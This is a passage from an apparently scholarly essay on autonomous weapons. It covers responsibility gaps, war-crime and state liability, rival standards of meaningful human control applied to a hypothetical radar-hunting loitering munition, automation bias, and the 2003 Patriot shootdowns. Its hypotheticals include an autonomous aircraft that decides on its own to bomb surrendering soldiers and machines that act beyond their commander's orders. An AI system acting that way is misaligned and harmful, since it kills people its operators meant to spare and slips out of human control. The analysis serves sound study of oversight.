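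Sparrow also assumes that if one agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what that agent does. This is false of people, since a woman who hires a killer is guilty of murder even though the killer acts freely. The aircraft's autonomy would therefore not excuse the officer by itself. If anything excuses her, it is that she could not have known what the aircraft would do.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, argue that the commander is typically still responsible when a robot kills wrongly, because someone has to plan the operation, set the robot's limits and order its use. They think responsibility requires a reasonable understanding of the foreseeable consequences. An officer who never asked how the robot responds to a white flag cannot use ignorance as an excuse, but one who asked and received a false answer from the manufacturer has a good excuse.

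In that case the manufacturer may be to blame. Royakkers and Olsthoorn observe that even a robot that learns acts within limits its designers set. They cite a robotic gun in South Africa that malfunctioned in October 2007 and fired five hundred explosive rounds, killing nine soldiers and injuring fourteen. An officer who ordered the use of such a gun would not deserve blame for a hidden fault, but a company that knew of the fault would. The gap is therefore much narrower than Sparrow thought. It remains when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still did something none of them could have foreseen.

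### Punishing the robot

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing robots, an idea most philosophers find absurd. The essay argues that a robot must respond to moral criticism to work well among people, because nobody can write rules in advance for everything people do. The robot would have "machine guilt", an internal state that represents what it did wrong and how serious it was, and changes how it rates similar actions in future. To avoid Sparrow's problem with robots that can suffer, the essay proposes a robot that feels no pain and has moral competence only in its military work, so that destroying it would not be like killing a soldier.

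In one version of the bombing in The Gradient, the aircraft has a more realistic motive. The enemy had recently pretended to surrender and then attacked, so the aircraft decided not to trust the column's white flags. Criticism might teach it that one ruse does not justify killing everyone who surrenders afterwards. That would be useful, but it resembles repairing a machine more than punishing a criminal. The essay accepts that whether we have reason to punish robots depends on why we punish people. A robot that can learn is a reasonable candidate for punishment if the aim is to reform offenders, but not if the aim is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve and the robot has no feelings.

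Punishing a robot might not make anyone feel that justice had been done. The philosopher John Danaher predicts that people will not want to punish robots and may look for a human scapegoat. The Gradient cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie, secretly controlled by the researchers, wrongly told people that they had lost a game. About 65 per cent of them considered it at least partly accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. But people who blame a robot over a game might still not accept its destruction as justice for a dead brother. If they did, an army could put the robot on trial to distract attention from the officers who sent it.

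### Accepting responsibility in advance

Royakkers and Olsthoorn favour a proposal by the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens that a senior officer could sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapon does in exchange for the prestige of high rank. If nobody will sign, the army should not use the weapon. In the case of the surrendering soldiers, everyone would know from the start whom to put on trial.

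The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard object that this kind of responsibility is merely nominal. It falls on people because of their position, whatever they intended or did, and so risks making them scapegoats. They add that a senior commander may know less about the weapon and the place than people lower down, because details are lost as reports move up the chain of command. Blame can also fall on the person nearest the machine, even if that person had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone".

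Taddeo and Blanchard's solution also relies on acceptance but sets stricter conditions. The people who design, develop and use the weapon must understand that it may do things nobody predicted, must be free to refuse, and must accept blame for the results as a judgement on their character. Taddeo and Blanchard describe this as a gamble and consider it permissible only for weapons not meant to kill or permanently injure people, so it could not justify sending out Sparrow's aircraft.

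Both proposals face the difficulty that agreeing to be punished does not make someone guilty. If a mother offered to go to prison in place of her son, a just court would refuse. People cannot take on guilt in advance as they can take on debts. Still, an officer who knows she will face trial has a strong reason to find out, before she launches the aircraft, how it responds to people who surrender.

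Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, avoid this difficulty by separating answering for a harm from being at fault for it. They discuss everyday AI agents, such as software that handles a researcher's correspondence, rather than weapons. In their view, a person who sets the rules for such an agent must answer for what it does even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability". By this standard, the officer would have to tell the families of the dead soldiers why she sent the aircraft and what she did to prevent the attack, but she would not have to confess to murder. This would give the families much of what Sparrow wanted for them.

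### What can go missing

Santoni de Sio (2021) separates four responsibility gaps. A gap in culpability means nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability means people cannot explain to those affected what happened, and a gap in public accountability means officials cannot explain it to citizens. A gap in active responsibility means the people who build and use a system do not recognise or carry out their duty to prevent harm. Liability, the legal duty to pay for the damage, is worth treating separately because the law can impose it on someone who deserves no blame.

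These come apart in three versions of the bombing:

| Question | The officer knew that the aircraft ignored surrenders | The testers skipped surrenders and hid this | Everyone took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deserves blame? | The officer | The testers | Nobody |
| Who could pay? | The state | The state or the manufacturer | The state, if the law does not require fault |
| Who owes an explanation? | The officer and the army | The testers and the army | The army |
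| Who must prevent a repetition? | The army | The army and the manufacturer | The army and the manufacturer |

The last version is the only one in which no one is to blame, and perhaps only for the first bombing. After that the flaw is foreseeable, and anyone who sends out the same aircraft unchanged is to blame for the second. A long series of blameless deaths would require a long series of different flaws, and it would then be hard to believe that using the aircraft was still reasonable.

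Even when somebody is guilty, the killing may go unexplained. The army may keep its records secret, or the engineers may be unable to work out why the software treated a white flag as a threat. An army can reduce this problem by recording what the weapon's sensors detected and which rules its software applied, but it has to install the recorder before the attack.

Designers and commanders can neglect their duty to prevent harm long before anyone dies. The designer may assume that commanders will watch the weapon closely, while the commander assumes that the designer has tested it for every situation. This gap in responsibility is probably the most dangerous, because closing it could save the soldiers in the column, while blame and compensation come only after they have been killed.

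### What a prosecutor must prove

A court cannot convict an officer of a war crime merely because her weapon killed people unlawfully. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, normally requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge. She intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. An officer who knew that her autonomous aircraft bombed every column that surrendered could therefore be guilty of killing the prisoners, but probably not if she knew only of a 1 in 1,000 risk that it would bomb them. For certain war crimes, some other courts have required only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. That standard would cover more officers, but not those who were careful.

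This gap already exists with ordinary weapons. In October 2015 a crewed American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, saying that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. Autonomous weapons could make such outcomes more common, because the people who launch them will often know less about the particular target than that crew did.

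Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if she had effective control over subordinates who committed crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. She need not have intended the crimes herself. Strictly, the doctrine does not apply when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, because the weapon cannot have criminal intent and so has committed no crime that she could have prevented. States could extend the doctrine by treaty to cover these cases. They would then be punishing the commander for carelessness with a weapon, which seems fair if she should have known what it would do.

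Lawyers have other doctrines for people who act through someone else. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of these doctrines to philosophers who write about killer robots. The Rome Statute, for example, covers crimes committed through another person, even if that person is not criminally responsible. A court can therefore convict an adult who uses a child to kill, which Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers overlooks. A court might regard the aircraft as a similar instrument or as a weapon, but in either case the prosecutor must show that the officer had the required intent.

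### Making the state pay

Civil courts can order compensation without finding anyone guilty of a crime. Asaro recommended liability law for robots in 2006, but ten years later he was less confident. He notes that a manufacturer's liability usually depends on which harms it could have foreseen, which is hard to decide when a system keeps learning. There may also be nobody else to sue. Someone attacked with a hammer can sue the attacker, but an autonomous machine has no such user between the manufacturer and the harm. Making the machine a legal person, like a corporation, would not solve the problem, because a court would still have to decide whether the defendant was one aircraft or every copy of its software, and how to punish it or make it compensate anyone.

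The simplest remedy is strict liability, under which the keeper of a wild animal must pay for any injury it causes, however good the cage was. Asaro worries that this rule would discourage companies from developing useful robots, because they could not predict what they would have to pay. That concern is reasonable for robots that care for the sick, but much less so for weapons. Having to pay for every wrongful death might make a government hesitate to send out an aircraft, which is the effect the rule should have.

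Crootof, the legal scholar who wanted to regulate the use of autonomous weapons, proposed a version of this for war. A tort is a wrong for which a court can order compensation. She used the term "war torts" for serious violations of humanitarian law that make a state liable. She argued that an autonomous weapon could destroy a village or shoot down an airliner without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. No court could then convict an individual, but the state could still have to pay. State liability would complement criminal trials, so an officer who intended the deaths would still go to prison.

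International law already supports part of this proposal. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the conduct of the state, whether a person or a machine carried it out. In their view, autonomy makes it harder to hold individuals responsible but does not reduce the state's responsibility.

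That still requires the state to have broken a rule, and it is not obvious that it has if everyone took reasonable care. Nayak and colleagues therefore suggest treaty language that would make a state responsible for harm its autonomous cyber weapons cause, even if no person chose the target. But they would excuse a state that could show that it had enough control over the weapon, as measured by a score they propose, and that the weapon acted outside its programmed limits. This exception would leave victims with nothing when a well-supervised weapon does something nobody programmed it to do, which is the case that most needs a rule that doesn't depend on fault.

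The larger problem is enforcement. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations that governments or investigators had attributed to states and found almost no compensation or legal consequences. The malware NotPetya, for example, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017, and no state has been held legally responsible. Families of people killed in war usually cannot sue a foreign government. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Germany was immune from claims in Italian courts even for Nazi war crimes.

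Victims therefore depend on their own government to press their case. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The surrendering soldiers' families might get a similar settlement if their country survived the war and had the influence to demand one. War torts would help them more if a treaty also created a claims commission they could apply to directly, and if the payments were large enough that a defence ministry would rather fix the aircraft than keep paying.

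## What counts as meaningful human control

An officer deserves blame for what a weapon does only if she had enough control over it. Asaro's argument and the arguments from dignity also require a person to control the decision to kill. Enough control is usually called "meaningful human control", but lawyers, philosophers and governments have proposed at least ten standards for it, and weapons that armies already own meet some of these standards but not others.

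### How the phrase arose

The phrase "meaningful human control" appeared in an article on robotic warfare in about 2001, but *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) credits the campaign group Article 36 with making it central to the debate. The group's April 2013 paper on British policy called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists the group's three requirements. Those who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects, and the reason for proposing each target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

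Roff and Moyes explain the thinking behind the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the diplomats who met in Geneva in April 2016. They write that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. But a person who merely presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them does not really control anything either, and the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude such cases. Article 36 said that "significant", "appropriate" or "necessary" could express the same idea.

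By May 2014 the phrase "meaningful human control" was a major theme of the Geneva talks. Amoroso and Tamburrini think governments liked it partly because a minister can understand it without knowing any engineering, and partly because of its "constructive ambiguity". A government that wanted a ban could take the phrase to exclude weapons that choose their own targets, while one developing such weapons could say its commanders already had meaningful control of them. Both could support the phrase and go on negotiating. In 2018 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council told the Geneva meeting that people should remain involved to some extent. Russia said it did not doubt "the necessity of maintaining human control over the machine".

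The purpose of control is also ambiguous. Horowitz and Scharre note that some people regard meaningful human control as a way of ensuring that weapons can comply with the existing laws of war. Others regard it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal. A sufficiently good machine might need less human control under the first view, but not under the second.

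### A munition that hunts radars

One example shows where the definitions disagree. An officer wants to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars before a raid. This morning her scouts saw three radar trucks somewhere in a square ten kilometres on each side, containing farmland and two villages. She releases a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, which circles over the square for up to an hour and searches for radar signals that match a stored list of military radars. It dives on the first match and explodes. If it finds no match, it destroys itself over an empty field. Enemy jamming prevents the officer from seeing what the munition detects or calling it back. She has trained with it and checked that its list contains no civilian radars.

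The radars are lawful targets, so the main worry is what might be next to them. An enemy can quickly move a mobile radar from empty ground to a place beside a school or hospital, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out. Civilians also move around. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people come within range of the explosion at each radar about once every two hours, at random times. If a site was clear at launch, the chance that somebody has arrived there within *t* hours is

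1 − e^(−t/2)

The chance that people have arrived at any given radar is about 4 per cent after five minutes and 39 per cent after an hour. The officer does not know which radar the munition will find, so she has to consider all three. The chance that people have arrived at one or more of them within the hour is 78 per cent. The real danger would be lower, because some of these people would have left before the munition struck. But her knowledge still goes out of date quickly, and it does so faster when she has more sites to consider.

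### What the operator must know

ICRAC proposed one of the strictest definitions in May 2014. It requires a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place she is attacking and to be able to respond if anything there has changed since she made her plan. She must think actively about the target and the likely harm, and have enough time to do so. There must also be a way to stop the attack quickly. The officer with the munition may have thought carefully before launch, but she does not meet this definition because she cannot see the area or stop the attack.

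Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without full knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If meaningful control has hardly ever existed in war, they argue, we cannot use its absence to identify what is new about autonomous weapons. They are right that "full" awareness is too much to demand. Their example of the rock is less convincing, because a rock lands within seconds, while the munition flies for up to an hour. A rule could exempt weapons like slings by requiring a way to stop only those that stay active for more than a few minutes.

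They prefer to start from the control that people have over weapons today. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, and knows only what his sensors and computers tell him. Horowitz and Scharre still think he has meaningful control, because he uses this information to judge whether the attack is lawful. They say the same of the automatic systems that at least thirty countries use to defend ships, vehicles and bases, since people decide when to switch them on and can switch them off. From such cases they derive three components:

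- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

The officer can satisfy all three. Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can call back after release, as long as trained operators understand how the weapons behave and where they fail. She could release the munition, but only if she had good grounds for thinking that the risk to the villagers was lawful.

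This definition fits military practice well, which makes it difficult to use in criticising that practice. Horowitz and Scharre consider it impractical to adopt a definition that rules out weapons people now use without controversy. That is sensible advice for a negotiator, but accepted practice can later be judged wrong. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them.

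Horowitz and Scharre also leave open who must exercise the control. A general who writes the rules of engagement makes a decision about force, and so does a captain who orders one attack. Roff and Moyes answer that people must have control over each attack at the tactical level, where someone has to apply the law to a particular situation. A general's orders cannot replace that judgement. They list four elements of control:

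- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome she wants, the technology, and the context in which it will operate;
- timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes insist on human control over each individual attack because the laws of war place duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. If a month-long search by a swarm of drones counted as a single attack, a commander could fulfil those duties by considering the whole month once. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will gradually broaden the meaning of "attack" in this way. They would therefore prohibit a weapon from moving from one attack to the next without a human order and a new legal judgement.

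The munition makes only one strike, so the officer could call the whole hour one attack. Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not say how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. But they also say that a wider area and a longer time make it harder for a commander to predict the outcome. The officer is trying to predict a strike that could occur at any of three unknown places at any time in the next hour. Their reasoning therefore counts against the munition, though they give no numerical limit for area or time. The lack of a radio link is a smaller obstacle, because they allow another system or process to intervene instead of a person. The timer that destroys the munition after an hour might qualify, although it would not protect a family who arrived after ten minutes.

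### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control that does not depend on who presses the button. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu (2025) summarise it in *Human-controllable AI*, a person is responsible for an action if it results from a process in her that recognises and responds to reasons, and if that process is her own. For example, a driver who would brake if a child ran into the road is responsible for how she drives, but a driver having a seizure is not.

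Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these conditions to systems made up of people and machines:

- *Tracking.* The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If the facts change so that there is a decisive reason against an attack, the system must not carry it out.
- *Tracing.* It must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understands what it can do and knows that others may justly hold her responsible for its effects.

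The munition meets the tracing condition because the officer understands the weapon, gave the order, and knows that she may have to answer for it. But it fails to track her reasons, because it responds to her reason for destroying military radars but not to her reason for sparing a school bus that has stopped beside one. It can detect only radar signals, so it will strike whether or not the bus is there. On this account, someone can be to blame for an attack by a weapon that was not under meaningful human control.

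The tracking condition could permit weapons that most other definitions forbid. A future munition that recognised the bus and broke off its dive might satisfy the condition with nobody supervising it. The condition would also rule out some weapons with a person in the loop, such as a drone whose exhausted operator approves every strike the software suggests.

One difficulty is deciding whose reasons the system must track. If a commander wants to kill villagers and his drones kill them, the drones have tracked his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that these are not relevant moral reasons, so the system fails their test. But this departs from the ordinary meaning of "control". We would normally say that the commander had complete control over the drones, which is why he is guilty of murder. The tracking condition therefore seems to be a better test of whether a weapon's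 behavior is morally acceptable than of whether someone controls it.

### Control that varies with the weapon and the place

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three requirements for human control from the main objections to autonomous weapons. A person must act as a "fail-safe" who prevents a malfunction from causing unlawful harm. Human control must preserve the legal conditions for holding someone responsible. A person, not a machine, must decide whether people live or die. In their later article, they call these three roles fail-safe actor, accountability attractor and moral agency enactor.

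They do not think that the same amount of control is necessary for every weapon. They distinguish five levels, slightly adapted from a scale by Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks the target, and a person can stop it |
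| L5 | A program selects and attacks the target with no human involvement after activation |

By default, every weapon would have to operate at L1 or L2. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons, depending on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. L3 might be enough if planners have already chosen a known target and an operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. L4 might be enough for a system that shoots down incoming shells. Any ability that makes a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or moving in a swarm, is a reason for more human control.

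Amoroso and Tamburrini reject L5 because they consider limits on area and time insufficient, unless the limits are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the targets. They accept a salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks, even if the missiles share out the tanks among themselves, but not Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator. An early version of Brimstone had only this autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for laser guidance that would let a person select the target.

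The officer's munition works at L5 and loiters, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would clearly forbid it. To comply, she would need a radio link so that someone could choose which radar to attack, but the jamming blocks it. She might have to postpone the raid or send pilots to find the radars, at greater risk to their lives. Either would be a serious sacrifice if the area turned out to be empty, but she cannot know that it will stay empty for the whole hour.

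The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC offered a more flexible approach. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, hold that the user must be reasonably certain about a weapon's effects in the place where she uses it, and must exercise her own judgement and intent in each specific attack. They divide the practical measures into three groups:

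- Controls on the weapon limit its types of target, its area and time of operation, and the size of its effects. They also include fail-safes, such as self-destruction if it leaves the area.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians away, for example with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone for ships, or confine the weapon to places where there are no civilians.
- Controls on the interaction between people and the weapon let a trained user supervise it, intervene and switch it off. These depend on a usable display and a fast enough radio link.

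Experts at a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 tested these measures on fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination suited them all. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that live supervision may be unnecessary for some weapons that attack objects, if controls on the weapon and the environment make its effects sufficiently certain. Weapons that attack people always need more human involvement, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded at any moment.

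If the radars were on warships in a closed area of sea, the officer might therefore be allowed to release the munition without a link. In farmland she has limited the type of target but cannot keep the villagers indoors, so she needs further limits. Searching a two-kilometre square for ten minutes would cover one twenty-fifth of the area for one-sixth of the time, and her scouts might be able to watch the whole square until just before launch. If they can't narrow down the radars' location that far, the munition would probably find nothing, and she would again have to wait or use another weapon.

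Boulanin and colleagues also count a weapon as effectively autonomous if the person who chooses or approves its targets rubber-stamps what the program calculates. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise argue that L2 and L3 provide control only if the operator understands what she is looking at, so they require displays that explain the machine's suggestions.

### Rival standards

The US Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgement before activation, so the department can permit a weapon at L5 if it considers the level of judgement appropriate. American diplomats have argued in Geneva that no fixed level suits every situation. Horowitz and Scharre list the measures that supported this standard in the department's 2012 directive, including safety features in hardware and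 software, realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, limits on operating time, protection against tampering, and training.

By this standard, the officer could release the munition once it had passed its tests and a review by senior officials. The standard could also forbid weapons that some of the other definitions might allow, such as a remote-controlled drone that an enemy could easily hack. But the department itself decides what is appropriate. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that high-ranking officials could override the directive's limits on autonomous targeting, and that a weapon that fails a national review today may pass after a policy change. The directive's engineering requirements are sound, but it does little to limit how much an army may delegate.

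The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued that control is spread over the whole targeting process. In NATO's version, a commander sets objectives, staff develop and check possible targets, and specialists match weapons to them. The commander then assigns forces, a crew plans and flies the mission, and others assess the result. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, and relies on intelligence officers and lawyers who examined it days earlier. If we looked only at the pilot, we would conclude that humans had little control over the attack.

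Air forces do work this way, but that does not show that good planning is enough. The Dutch government came close to saying it is with its "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. This standard could permit the munition if the officer's staff had studied the square and its villages carefully, however little control she had after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this works for targets whose location planners know in advance, but not for targets that turn up during a mission. The ICRC also rejected the idea as an inadequate account of what humanitarian law requires. The example supports these objections. If the officer's staff knew exactly where the radars were, they could send an ordinary missile. She is using a loitering munition because they do not have that information, and control at the planning stage depends on it.

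Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" instead of control. She doubted that operators under pressure can exercise the control others demand of them. She argued that people should certify an autonomous weapon for use only after rigorous testing shows that it performs better than people would in similar circumstances. Under this standard, the officer could release the munition if tests had shown that it caused fewer wrongful deaths than aircrews sent to find the same radars. Without that evidence, she could not use it even if a careful operator approved every strike.

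Certification would catch design faults that no operator could notice in time. But it applies to a type of weapon, and the officer has to decide about one square on one afternoon. She can learn little about farmland from a certificate based on tests in empty desert. Even a certificate for farmland would describe average performance, which might not hold on market day. Certification seems necessary, but someone must still judge whether the present situation resembles the tests.

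The newest alternative to meaningful human control is "meaningful human command". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that human control requires people to be able to intervene, which jamming may prevent, and that it wastes the speed of autonomous machines. They draw on mission command, a practice that began in the Prussian army, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. They propose that a machine act on its own within the bounds of its commander's intent, and say it could divide up its mission and delegate parts to other machines. They took the term "meaningful human command" from Kate Devitt, who in 2023 had proposed orders modelled on the advance directives that patients write for their doctors.

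In the worked example, a robot vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and he chooses one under trees that is slower than the direct route but better hidden. He tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this during the journey and approves it.

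Most people would want the vehicle to do this, but it is much less clear that they would want the same from a weapon. Suppose one of the radar trucks drives three hundred metres outside the officer's square and stops in a village. A munition that interpreted its orders as freely as the vehicle did could follow the truck, because the officer's purpose was to make the raid safe. Boulanin and colleagues would want it to turn back or destroy itself at the boundary. If the vehicle misjudges its commander's intent, the soldier it is trying to save may die, but the same mistake by the munition may kill people who have nothing to do with the officer's mission.

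The comparison with mission command also fails on responsibility. A lieutenant who exceeds her orders can explain herself to a court, and knowing this makes her careful. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and they place accountability with the military unit as a whole. This might work if the machine could never relax the limits its commander set, but then the proposal would differ little from that of Horowitz and Scharre, who also let a commander set a weapon's task and leave it to carry out the task unsupervised.

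### Where the verdicts differ

Assuming that the munition works as designed, the ten standards give these answers:

| Standard | May the officer release it? | Why | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | No | She cannot see the area or stop the attack | A live picture and a way to call it back |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if she has enough information to judge the attack lawful | Her decision at launch is informed | Reports of villagers near the radars |
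| Roff and Moyes | Probably not | She cannot predict the particular attack well enough | A much smaller area and shorter time |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | It cannot respond to civilians near a radar | Sensors that detect civilians and stop the attack |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | It works at L5 and loiters | A link through which a person chooses the radar |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Not over farmland | She cannot be reasonably certain of its effects | An area without civilians, tighter limits, or supervision |
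| US Department of Defense | Yes, after tests and review | Officials consider her judgement before launch appropriate | A failed test or a new policy |
| Control through the whole targeting process | Probably, if planning counts as enough | Her staff examined the area and the likely targets | Careless planning |
| Cummings | Yes, if certified | It does better than people in similar conditions | Tests in which aircrews do better |
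| Hepworth and colleagues | Yes, if it can follow her intent | She set its purpose and limits | Orders it cannot interpret reliably |

Most of the disagreement is about the hour after launch. The standards that permit the munition accept that people can make all the necessary judgements before launch. The standards that forbid it require either that a person, or at least the machine, respond to what happens in the square during that hour, or that the limits be so tight that little can happen. The difference matters much less over a closed area of sea, where no civilians will appear. Over farmland, the stricter standards have the better case, because a careful judgement at launch may be wrong by the time the munition strikes.

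### A standard that everyone can accept

Many governments endorse the phrase "meaningful human control", but it may not restrict any of them. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, it could become an "empty platitude" that appears to solve the problem of autonomous weapons without doing so. The radar example supports this warning, because an army could cite a published standard to justify either releasing the munition or refusing to. By 2025 the UN experts' group was using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is at least as open to interpretation.

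Roff and Moyes reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of the word "meaningful", which is to show that states still have to work out which form of control is necessary. States that accept the general requirement then have a reason to do so. Roff and Moyes add that telling armies to obey existing law is not enough, because the law depends on words such as "attack" that armies can reinterpret to suit new weapons. This is a good defence of the phrase as the start of a negotiation, but a government can also accept the general requirement and then spend years avoiding the details.

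A rule on human control needs specific terms to restrict an army. The British rules of engagement in Afghanistan led to a change in Brimstone because they required more than "appropriate" control. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule would similarly require a person to choose the targets of any weapon that states had not agreed to exempt. A government that wanted to use munitions like the officer's would have to ask openly for an exception and persuade other governments to grant it, so governments that already own such munitions are unlikely to accept the rule.

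## How well people control the weapons they supervise

Most standards for human control give a person the power to approve or stop an attack, and assume that she will use it when something goes wrong. Accidents and experiments give reason to doubt that she will. People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to believe it even when it is wrong, and when they suddenly have to step in, they often don't know enough about the situation to do it well.

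### Why supervision is difficult

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. An operator may act on a false alarm "even in the face of contradictory evidence", as Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* puts it, or miss a real danger because no alarm sounded. Relying on a machine is a bias only when the operator defers to it more than its reliability justifies. If software identifies aircraft correctly 99 times in 100 and the operator manages 90, she should usually defer to it. People also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and ignore a machine that does better than they do.

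Situational awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what will probably happen next. A pilot who flies by hand maintains it without much effort because she needs it all the time. A supervisor has to maintain it by watching a screen on which nothing may go wrong for hours, and people are bad at that. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation also takes away practice. Designers automate the routine work and leave the emergencies to the operator, who faces the hardest cases with skills she rarely uses.

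All this makes it hard for an operator to take over on short notice. She must notice that the machine is wrong, work out what is happening, choose what to do and do it in the time left. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a case in which human review works as intended. Software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and leaves him alone. But they warn that a person in or on the loop may not understand the system, be able to watch every step, or intervene fast enough, or may trust the machine too much. More time would help with some of these problems, but it would do little if the guard never looked at the video.

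### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In a 2017 paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, called it one of the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

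The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which a Patriot battery destroyed over Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

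A person was therefore in the loop and approved the shot, but nearly everything she could have based a refusal on was missing or wrong:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq might have had, and were broad enough to include a descending aircraft.
- The Tornado's identification device had a fault, probably a loss of power, and its crew did not know.
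- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The crew's training had covered threats in general, but had not focused on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

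The army also trained Patriot crews to fire early and "to trust the Patriot system". The board of inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew could have held fire, but their training discouraged them from waiting.

The second aircraft was an American F/A-18, which a Patriot system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both cases and found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic". Such a protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about sixty batteries deployed, there were millions of chances for one to observe a friendly aircraft.

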